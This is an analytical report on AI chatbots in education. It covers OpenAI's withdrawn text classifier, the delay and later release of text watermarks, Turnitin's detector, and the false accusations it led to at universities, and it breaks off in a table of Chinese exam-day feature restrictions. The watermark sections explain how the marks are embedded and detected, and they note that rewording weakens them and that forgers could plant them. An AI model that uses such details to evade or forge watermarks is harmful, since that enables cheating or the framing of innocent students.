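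The ALEKS researchers never observed anyone using AI, and they could not link a particular student's failed test to a word problem pasted into a chatbot. A school that blamed a chatbot for its exam results would have even less evidence than Boston University had against the essay companies.

These studies estimate, at best, how chatbots affected students. A duty to warn depends on how much of the harm came from schools being unprepared, and none of the researchers compared schools that had a warning with schools that did not. Much of the loss would probably have happened even with a warning. One result from China does suggest that time to adapt helps. The fall in exam scores after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025, and Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were gradually adjusting. Better chatbots might also explain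 part of the improvement.

A study planned before ChatGPT's launch could have produced better evidence. In autumn 2022, OpenAI or a university working with it could have given students in a few hundred schools a short supervised test and an ordinary homework task, then repeated both every term. Lee and Pope's team had a baseline only because they were already studying cheating, and Chirikov had one because of a Texas law about syllabi. OpenAI could also have opened ChatGPT in some American states a term before others, choosing the order at random, and used account creation dates instead of students' memories. Differences between the early and late states would have been strong evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

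Such a study would have been limited, because students in the states that got access later would have borrowed accounts and a single term is too short to show the full effect. In China, the full loss took about six months to appear in monthly exam scores and two years to appear in entrance exam scores. The study would also have required OpenAI to expect ChatGPT to matter, and hardly anyone there did.

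A blind marking test like the one at Reading would have been much easier, since that one needed 63 scripts, a few paid markers and one exam season. Programmers could already use GPT-3.5, so OpenAI or any university could have run one during the summer 2022 exams.

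## OpenAI's detector and its unreleased watermark

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it already had a working prototype of a watermark that might have helped schools recognise the chatbot's writing. One of its researchers had described the watermark in a public lecture about two weeks earlier, but OpenAI released ChatGPT without it. Two months after the launch, the company offered teachers a much weaker tool, the AI Text Classifier, and withdrew it within six months. It did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, after European Union law had begun to require one, and only for users in the EU.

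### The AI Text Classifier

OpenAI released the classifier on 31 January 2023, after weeks of discussion in schools and colleges about cheating, as Fortune (2023) reported. Anyone could paste in a text for free and have the software assess whether a machine had written it. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), researchers collected texts by people, had language models from several developers write on the same topics, and trained another language model to distinguish the human texts from the machine-written ones.

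OpenAI tested the classifier on a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier correctly labelled 26 percent of the AI-written texts and wrongly labelled 9 percent of the human-written ones. It missed so many partly because OpenAI had set it to flag a text only at high confidence.

Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 20. At these rates, the classifier flags about 5 of the 20 and about 7 of the 80 that students wrote, so most of the flagged students are innocent. A clean result is hardly more useful. About 15 of the 88 unflagged essays, or 17 percent, are also the chatbot's, compared with 20 percent of all the essays before the check. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than a quarter of the essays are AI-written.

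The errors also add up over a school year. If they were random, a student who wrote ten essays herself would have a 61 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the same students would probably be wrongly flagged repeatedly, because the classifier relies on writing style, which doesn't change much from one essay to the next.

The classifier may have done better on ordinary essays than on the challenge set. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported another measure, the probability that the classifier gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set, where the company's earlier detector had reached only 0.43. The announcement gave no figure for student essays, which might have fallen anywhere in that range.

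OpenAI openly warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could be extremely confident in wrong judgments about texts unlike its training material. That material included web text and example answers people had written for an earlier OpenAI system, neither of which much resembles a fifteen-year-old's schoolwork. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the classifier "will be wrong sometimes", and OpenAI advised against using it as the main basis for a decision.

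In the announcement, OpenAI also made its first clear request for schools' views. It invited teachers, administrators, parents and students to comment through a form, and asked whether an imperfect tool was useful. OpenAI said it was already talking to educators in the United States about what they were seeing in class. However, this consultation was about the detector, and it came two months after the release of the chatbot that made the detector necessary.

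On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". The company had published that rate on the day of release, so the trial seems to have shown that a detector with such low accuracy was not useful. Students bore the risk of false accusation while the classifier was available. Times Higher Education reported that many universities had by then turned to commercial detectors such as Turnitin's.

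### How a watermark works

A classifier has to guess from style, whereas a watermark gives the developer a pattern of its own to search for.

Chatbots write one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the company's server draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent a year's leave working on AI safety at OpenAI, designed a watermark that changes only how the token is drawn. For simplicity, the steps below treat every token as a word.

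1. The server takes the last few words of the text and a secret key, and computes from them a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate next word. The numbers are pseudorandom, which means that they look random to anyone without the key, but the key and the same few words always give the same numbers.
2. The model supplies the probability *p* of each candidate, as usual.
3. The server picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p).

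Imagine that a chatbot has just written "Macbeth is driven by" and is choosing among three words.

| Next word | Probability *p* | Key's number *r* | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambition | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| guilt | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| fear | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The server writes "guilt". With different preceding words the key would give different numbers, and "ambition" would usually win. In fact it would win exactly 60 percent of the time. The chance that a word's r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p. The chance that all the other words fall below x is x^(1−p), since their probabilities add up to 1−p. The chance that the word wins is therefore

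∫₀¹ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = p.

Each word keeps the probability the model gave it, so a reader sees nothing odd in one word choice, or in a thousand made after different words. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls this kind of watermark unbiased.

To check an essay, the developer uses the key to recompute *r* for each word. In an essay written without the chatbot, *r* averages about 0.5, because the student's word choices don't depend on the key. In a watermarked essay the average is higher. A word that the model chose with probability *p* has an average *r* of 1/(1+p), which is 0.77 for "guilt" and 0.91 for "fear". A single high *r* is not evidence of a watermark, but an average of 0.7 over several hundred words would be almost impossible by chance.

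The formula also implies that watermarks fail where the model has little choice of words. If only one word is possible, *p* is 1 and the average is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. A worked solution in algebra leaves far fewer choices of wording than an essay on *Macbeth*, which has hundreds.

A teacher has only the essay, not the student's request to the chatbot or the model's probabilities. The detector can work without these because *r* depends only on the key and the nearby words. Aaronson has called making this possible the main technical problem that his scheme solved.

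A simpler approach would be for OpenAI to store everything ChatGPT writes and check essays against that record. Aaronson raised this possibility and gave two objections. Search results might reveal how other people had used ChatGPT, and the database could not distinguish text that only ChatGPT would produce from text that anybody might, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### Counting green words

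Another method makes the statistics easier to see. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each word, the preceding text determines a pseudorandom split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The server raises the probability of every green word a little, so that the model uses more of them than it otherwise would. Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green words in a text and calculate

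z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

where T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall.

In a text of 200 words with half the vocabulary green, an ordinary writer would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text contains 130, then z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The normal approximation puts the chance of a surplus that large at about 1 in 90,000, while an exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) criticises the z-test because this approximation wrongly flags human text more often than the theory predicts. The difference would matter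 to an exam board that checked millions of scripts.

Even so, a school that set its threshold at 130 would expect to flag about one in 75,000 texts that students wrote themselves. OpenAI's classifier, at its 9 percent error rate, would flag 6,750 of the same 75,000. The school can also choose its rate of false flags in advance by moving the threshold. That rate barely depends on who wrote the essay, because a plain or formulaic style doesn't make a student's words more likely to match a key she has never seen.

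The green-list method distorts the writing because it changes the model's probabilities. A smaller list and a stronger preference for its words make the watermark detectable in shorter texts but increase the distortion. Aaronson's method avoids this distortion, but it always picks the same word once the key and the preceding words are fixed, so a user who asks again may get less variety. Rewording a text weakens either kind of watermark.

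### Why OpenAI held it back

Aaronson gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* to a student club in Austin at about the time OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT, and he posted the transcript on 28 November 2022, two days before the launch. He was not free to discuss the company's newest systems, but he guessed that GPT's essays would get at least a B in most courses and predicted that students everywhere would be "sorely tempted" to use such models for term papers. The first use he gave for the watermark was preventing academic plagiarism.

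OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built the prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson hoped the company would include it in future GPT releases. A student in the audience asked him to delay it until after graduation in May 2026, and the student got that delay.

The lecture weakens one defence of the launch. The people who prepared ChatGPT told Heaven that they had not seen it as a completely new risk, and they may well have meant it. But someone else at OpenAI had identified the risk to schoolwork and a colleague had built a prototype that partly addressed it, and neither the forecast nor the prototype changed the release.

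In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly a third of whom said they would use it less if it had a watermark. That summer OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated content, "such as a watermarking system", according to Columbia Journalism Review. When OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July, its note mentioned a commitment only on audio and visual content and promised more research on text.

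The Journal made the story public in August 2024. By then, The Decoder (2024) reports, OpenAI had debated the watermark for about two years, had kept it ready for about one, and could reportedly release it at the press of a button. Internal documents put it at 99.9 percent effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. That would just meet the standard OpenAI had set for a working detector in 2019. But the figure measures how often the tool recognised ChatGPT's output, not how often it would mistake an honest writer's work for ChatGPT's, which is what a school would most want to know.

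OpenAI answered that it was taking a "deliberate approach". A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media said that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-native English speakers. The company was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

Students can circumvent a watermark, but many who cheat do not disguise it, and the Reading experiment showed that they hardly needed to. A watermark would have had a good chance of detecting that experiment's 1,500-word essays, which were far longer than it needed. Students could also switch to a chatbot without a watermark, but few had a comparable free one in the winter of 2022. The watermark would have been most useful to schools at the launch, and it lost value with each new chatbot that had none.

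Detectors that judge style may mistake a non-native writer's own essay for a machine's, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a watermark detector. OpenAI's worry, according to Cloud Wars, was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who have good reason to use one. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an essay has little to fear, since nearly all the words remain the writer's. But a student who drafts in Polish and has ChatGPT translate the draft would hand in a fully watermarked essay, even though the ideas and arguments were the student's own. A school could deal with that by deciding what a positive result means before it accuses anyone, so the problem is more a reason to use a detector carefully than to go without one.

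Aaronson gives a less flattering explanation. In an August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he writes that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about the product, because customers who disliked watermarking might leave for a competitor that didn't use it. As the watermark's inventor, he has an interest in the matter, but the user survey supports his account.

The fear of losing customers had some basis. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, adopted a watermark in 2026, the technology blogger John Gruber attacked it and doubted that a detectable signal could be added without making the prose worse. Aaronson replied that the model was already choosing among its words at random, so there was no purer original to spoil. His argument is stronger, at least for unbiased watermarks, but a company can still lose customers who mistakenly believe that a watermark makes the writing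 worse.

A developer that watermarks its text when its competitors don't risks losing customers, and the teachers who would gain most from the watermark are not among those customers. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve this problem by requiring every developer to watermark text, but the state's law covered only audio and visual content.

### Watermarks after the EU law

Google adopted a text watermark without being legally required to. Its SynthID method for text, described in a scientific paper in October 2024, resembles Aaronson's. The model proposes several candidate words, and the key decides which one wins a knockout tournament. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google tested the method on part of the traffic to its chatbot, Gemini, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's figure of nearly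 a third came from asking people what they would do if they knew about a watermark, while Google's users were rating answers that looked no different to them.

But Google heavily restricted who could check for the mark. Aaronson writes that this made it of limited use to his academic colleagues, who have been "begging" him for a way to tell whether students are using AI to cheat.

China's 2025 national standard instead requires explicit labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and specifies where each label must appear and what it must contain, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). A visible label informs readers who see the original, but a student copying an answer into an essay has a reason to leave it out.

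The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated output, including text, in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to a timeline by the company Switas. The Act prescribes no particular watermark. In January, an independent expert finished the European Commission's study of the options, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), and by mid-August about 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on the subject. Developers therefore had two years' notice of the rule, guidance on how to meet it, and four extra months for older products, while schools had none of this before ChatGPT's release.

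The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the law's separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and does not apply after proper human review. The duty therefore does not cover a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, though doing so breaks the school's rules.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID to mark text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe. According to the company's explanation, published on 14 August, the key can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but it cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A negative result also does not mean that a person wrote the text, since another chatbot may have done so.

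In early September, OpenAI's customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, still listed watermarks for images and audio but none for text. OpenAI moved last, announcing a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October and saying it would add it to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that business customers anywhere can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API, but that it is off by default. OpenAI said it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before going further, which applies the reasoning of iterative deployment to a safeguard.

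Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's paper on the method, explained it in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper, published as 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* (2026). Suppose the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the odds stay even across all keys. Under any one key the model can still choose either word, which preserves some of the variety that a fixed choice would remove. The watermark's strength depends on a limit on how much it may reduce this freedom.

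OpenAI reported that its detector, when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, found the watermark in about 80 percent of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95 percent of those of roughly 300. The rate was substantially lower for passages on mathematics, as one would expect from the formula for *r*. The table applies the 300-word rate to the same imaginary class of 100, in which a chatbot wrote 20 of the essays.

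| Tool | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Text Classifier, 2023 | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| textGrain, 2026 | 19 | 1 | 4% |

This is a large improvement, but it assumes that all 20 students used a watermarked version of ChatGPT and handed in its text unchanged. A 1 percent error rate would also mean flagging about ten of every thousand honest essays. A school would want a much stricter setting before accusing anyone, but it would then miss more of the short answers.

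Schools cannot choose the setting for now because they cannot use the detector. OpenAI gives access case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's support pages describe a detection service with similarly limited access, which the company plans to widen. Both companies have good reason to be cautious. Cheats could test their text against a public detector, as they could with GPT-2's, and some attackers can reverse-engineer and forge a watermark, which might let them plant it in an innocent person's work. However, OpenAI already lets the public check whether one of its tools made an image, while teachers still can't check an essay in the same way.

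Outsiders also can't easily find out whether the marks are there. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined Claude without the key, using prompts that should expose a watermark's preference for certain words. A published test detected the watermark in a small model on the researcher's own computer, but found nothing in ten attempts on a Claude model that Anthropic said was marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in that Claude model and none in two others. By the researcher's own rules the result was inconclusive, because the model with the pattern refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others. Anthropic has since started marking the two comparison models, and one of them then developed a similar pattern. This is decent circumstantial evidence that the watermark is real, but getting it took a specialist and thousands of queries.

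## Turnitin's AI detector and false accusations

On 4 April 2023, before OpenAI had provided a watermark, Turnitin added an AI-text detector to the plagiarism checker that many universities already used. This was the second sudden release universities faced that academic year, after ChatGPT, and they raised some of the same objections. But this time they were paying the developer, so they had some power to refuse.

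### A new tool in the exam season

Turnitin began the groundwork for its AI detector nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Turnitin launches new AI writing detector for educators and universities*. The company first showed the technology publicly in January 2023. Before the launch, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, put the false positive rate at less than 1 percent in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*. Universities therefore knew a detector was coming, but many had no chance to test it.

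Turnitin built the detector, which it called a preview, to serve more than 10,700 institutions with 62 million students, by its own count. The University of Adelaide's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Preview* (2023) explains that staff found a new percentage in the report they already used to check for copying. The percentage was an estimate of how much of the text a machine had written, and the report highlighted the suspect passages. Students could not see the score.

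Turnitin gave some customers more notice than others. British customers could find the detector's start date in Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), which dates from March. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee got less than a day's notice and at first could not turn the feature off, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023).

British universities could opt out of the detector, at least temporarily, after UCISA, a membership body for technology in education, raised the matter with Turnitin. Techzine reported that Cambridge was among those planning to do so. The day after the launch, McMahon and Hutt told University of Manchester staff that the university was opting out along with "the majority of UK universities" (*Use of AI (Artificial Intelligence) detection tools in Turnitin*, 2023).

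Bournemouth University's *Turnitin’s new AI writing detection capability* gives the fullest reasons. The tool would have arrived mid-year, just before the busiest assessment period. The university had not tested it, consulted staff about the guidance they would need, or told students. It was still rewriting its academic offences policy to cover AI, and Turnitin had supplied no detailed evidence of the tool's accuracy. Staff would have seen a score without knowing what to do about it.

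The universities that refused also faced accusations of letting students cheat, according to Erudera's *UK Universities Criticized for Not Addressing AI-Assisted Cheating* (2023). The accusations had some force, since markers in the Reading exam test that summer rarely noticed a chatbot's work. But the Reading researchers used GPT-4, and Turnitin had built the first version of its detector to recognise the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the tool might not have helped much.

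Few other customers refused. Honi Soit, a student newspaper in Sydney, reported that 2 percent, or a little over 200 institutions, had asked Turnitin not to display the score. British universities probably made up a large part of them. In July Chechitelli said that almost 98 percent of institutions had enabled the detector, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). But Turnitin had switched it on for them, so that figure includes any institution that did nothing.

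### What "less than 1 percent" meant

Seven weeks after the launch, Chechitelli qualified the accuracy claim. Turnitin (2023) reported that real use was giving different results from the laboratory, so the company had run 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector. The detector made more mistakes when it judged less than 20 percent of a paper to be AI-written, and the claimed error rate of less than 1 percent applied only above that level. K-12 Dive, an education news site, noted that Chechitelli did not give the error rate for the lower scores.

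Turnitin put an asterisk on scores under 20 percent, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changed how it treated opening and closing sentences, which it had flagged too often. It had considered hiding low scores, but teachers wanted to see them. By June 2026 it had stopped reporting low scores. These were sensible corrections, but the company could have run the same test before April, because the 800,000 papers already existed.

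Turnitin also reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4 percent, meaning that people wrote about 4 of every 100 sentences the detector highlights. More than half of these errors were next to AI-written text.

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector on 16 August 2023, after several months of testing it and talking to Turnitin and other universities. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT existed. At a 1 percent error rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Turnitin claimed a rate below 1 percent, so the number might have been smaller, but that rate excluded papers with low AI scores.

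By 14 May 2023 Turnitin had checked 38.5 million papers and flagged 9.6 percent of them, about 3.7 million, as more than 20 percent AI-written. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of all the papers it checked, those 385,000 papers would be roughly a tenth of the ones it flagged.

Another of Vanderbilt's reasons was that Turnitin said its detector looked for patterns common in AI writing but would not say which ones. The University of British Columbia (UBC), which also declined the detector, pointed out that a plagiarism report shows the copied source, whereas an AI report gives an instructor nothing to check against. Students also have nothing specific to rebut. Outsiders had trouble checking Turnitin's accuracy claims, and the company declined to provide its service for the tests in Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*.

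Turnitin warned teachers not to treat a score as proof and told them to talk with the student. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* called this guidance "laudable". The advice was good, but it left each instructor to deal with the tool's mistakes.

### Writers in a second language

A detector can misjudge some groups of students much more often than its average error rate suggests. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5 percent of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector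 flagged 89 of the 91.

The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A detector feeds the text to a model and records the probability p that the model gave each word before seeing it. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, their perplexity is about 2.9. If the writer replaces the last two with less probable words, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to about 16. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so many early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple sentences.

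The 18 essays that all seven tools flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent. This supports their explanation, but the flags were not entirely wrong, because ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay.

The test was small and covered early tools, most of them built on GPT-2. The two sets of essays differed in subject and purpose as well as in the writers' first language. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested, and the company later reported a significant gap for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

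People still cite the 61 percent figure. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, November 2026) used it as evidence against detectors in general, without mentioning that the test was more than three years old.

### Better detectors

The best commercial tools now make far fewer mistakes. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them and an older open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output, using news stories, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics. The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the three researchers.

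| Test | Human-written texts | Detectors | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven early tools | 61% on average |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai | 0 to 2.4%, depending on tool and genre |
| Jabarian and Imas | The same passages | Older open-source tool | 31 to 78%, depending on genre |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | Pangram, GPTZero | None |
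| Epoch AI | The same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 | 13 openly available tools | 0 to 100%, depending on tool |

The range in the last row matters most for fairness because it shows how much the choice of detector affects non-native writers. A detector called Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, while one of the oldest methods flagged all of them. Editing by a native speaker raised the error rates of some detectors and lowered those of others, which suggests that many of them respond to style as well as authorship.

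Part of the improvement may come from training. Pangram's developers say they repeatedly use "hard-negative mining", which generally means finding human texts that a detector gets wrong and training it further on similar ones. GPTZero still relies partly on perplexity but wrongly flagged none of the human-written texts in Epoch's test, so perplexity was probably not the whole problem.

These results have limits. Jabarian and Imas set each tool's threshold using the same texts they tested it on, which makes the tools look more accurate. Their texts included no student essays, Epoch's texts came from well-known writers, and neither team tested Turnitin. Finding no false positives in 495 passages is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6 percent, which would mean about 450 false flags on Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers.

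*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which studies a setting closer to the classroom, found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays submitted before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. The error rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant sends several. If errors were random and occurred at a rate of 1 percent, an honest student who wrote 40 essays during a degree would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 4 percent.

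Turnitin's detector also flagged none of the essays that people had written alone in a small study of 81 essays, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also runs an AI company, conducted the study. The detector's scores for essays that mixed human and AI writing were unreliable. It often overstated the AI share when that was between 15 and 40 percent, and understated it above 70 percent. A student who used a chatbot for a few paragraphs could therefore seem to have used it more than she did.

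UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) discusses Turnitin data suggesting that most Australian university assignments contain some AI writing. A detector's score doesn't show whether the lecturer allowed the AI use or the student declared it, so a correct score can still lead to a false accusation.

### Australian Catholic University

Staff at Australian Catholic University (ACU) made nearly 6,000 referrals for academic misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them over AI, according to internal documents seen by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that the university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. A quarter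 of the ABC's total would be about 1,500.

This figure is not a count of innocent students, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and investigators may have dismissed others for lack of proof. But an innocent student may also have accepted a penalty to end the matter. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

One was Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student, who got the accusation by email during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. ACU took six months to clear her and marked her transcript "results withheld" in the meantime. She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position, though an employer might have turned her down anyway.

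A paramedic student received a report with 84 percent of an essay highlighted. That score is the share of the text that the detector attributes to AI, not the probability that the student cheated. When the student asked for more evidence, ACU sent the same essay without the highlighting. ACU asked other students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

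ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff not to use the Turnitin score as the only evidence, because of the risk of false positives. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on the score alone, but emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicated that staff regularly relied on it. The guidance also listed other signs to look for. Some, such as fabricated references, are good evidence that something is wrong, but the "absence of typographical errors" might only show that a student had proofread.

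ACU turned the detector off on 17 March 2025. ACU's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) describes this as a pilot that followed "thorough consultation". According to internal documents, the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Complaints continued after the detector was turned off, and that September a student posted online about an accusation of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate.

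Teachers are not a reliable substitute for detection software. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which even experienced teachers correctly identified only 38 percent of AI-written texts and were overconfident in their judgements.

### Detection in 2026

Universities remain divided over AI detectors. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500, assuming a 1 percent error rate. The university's hearing boards cleared the student in a third of the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, because the detector's score was the only evidence. CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm* reports that Curtin University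 in Australia planned to switch off Turnitin's detector from January 2026. The University of Melbourne has kept it but says it does not treat a score as proof, according to its students' union, UMSU.

Some schoolteachers buy AI detectors themselves, as the English teacher Paige Wyatt did. Most American students now use AI for schoolwork, so a detector's flag is more likely to be right than it was in 2023. But the flag is weaker evidence that a student broke a rule, because many teachers allow some AI use.

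Constantin (2026) reported in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that some companies selling software to disguise AI text also sell detectors.

The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, advised them on 11 November 2026 to change their assessments. The Financial Times reported that the regulator's strategy director, Josh Fleming, considered detection software too unreliable for disciplinary use and wanted assessments in which cheating was not an option. The regulator recommends more in-person exams, presentations and oral examinations, and has threatened to fine universities that fail to prevent misuse. Fleming praised the University of Bath for setting some assessments that students must do without AI and others that assume they will use it.

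The regulator based its advice on research with the sector body Advance HE, which gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Participants reported that students can use AI to do many unsupervised assessments well in very little time. Given the recent accuracy tests, Fleming's view of detectors seems harsh, at least for the best tools and unaltered text. But even a very accurate detector cannot show whether a student was allowed to use AI or give a disciplinary panel a source to examine, so the case for redesigning assessments does not depend on the old error rates.

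Universities UK, which represents the institutions, replied that many had already made major changes and that different subjects need different methods. The regulator acknowledged criticism that it had been slow to set clear rules in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Students suffered most, and they suffered before they had been found to have done anything wrong. Amanda White and Guy Curtis, who study academic integrity in Australia, surveyed 771 students in 2024, and 22 said their university had investigated them for misconduct. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, a level normally seen in only about 2 percent of people, according to UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026). Only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress.

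The group is tiny, the students were recalling past feelings, and the investigations covered every kind of misconduct, not only AI use. Some of the students may have been guilty, but innocent students go through the same process, and the distress was worse when that process took longer. Non-native English speakers also made up a larger share of the students who had faced allegations than of those who had not.

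The referrals took up staff time. ACU told one student that a ten-week wait was acceptable because it had so many referrals and too few people to handle them. Union representative Leah Kaufmann told the ABC that lecturers were struggling to keep up with rules that kept changing.

Missed AI use also harms students who do their own work, because they compete for marks with classmates whose AI use goes unnoticed. Turnitin says it deliberately misses some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations. This is reasonable, because undetected AI use harms each honest student only slightly, while a false accusation can delay a student's degree.

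A university can reduce the harm to accused students by changing its procedure, whichever detector it uses. The University of Sydney has never given its staff a detector, and it accepts that it bears the burden of proof. Its markers are not allowed to treat a student's silence or lack of drafts as a sign of guilt.

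## Features switched off for exams, and coursework agents left on

A university runs a detector after the student has handed in the work, but a developer can act earlier by temporarily blocking one kind of request and leaving other features on. Chinese companies did this for the national university entrance exam in June 2025 and again in 2026. The American companies whose AI agents can complete ordinary coursework have been much less willing to restrict them.

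### China's entrance exam

Students across China sit the university entrance exam, the gaokao, at fixed hours each June. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that about 13.4 million students took part that year and that the exam is often their only chance to impress admissions officials.

During exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, the main chatbot companies restricted answers to photographed questions. Photographing a question is probably the quickest way to cheat with a chatbot, because it saves typing out a long mathematics problem. *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (Ding and City News Service, 2026) reports that the companies did not all restrict the same things.

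| App | Company | Restriction during exam hours in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Photo recognition off |
| Kimi | Moonshot | All picture uploads refused |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Other pictures recognised, test papers refused |
| Quark | Alibaba | Question answering off, general picture recognition on |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Landscapes recognised, exam questions refused |

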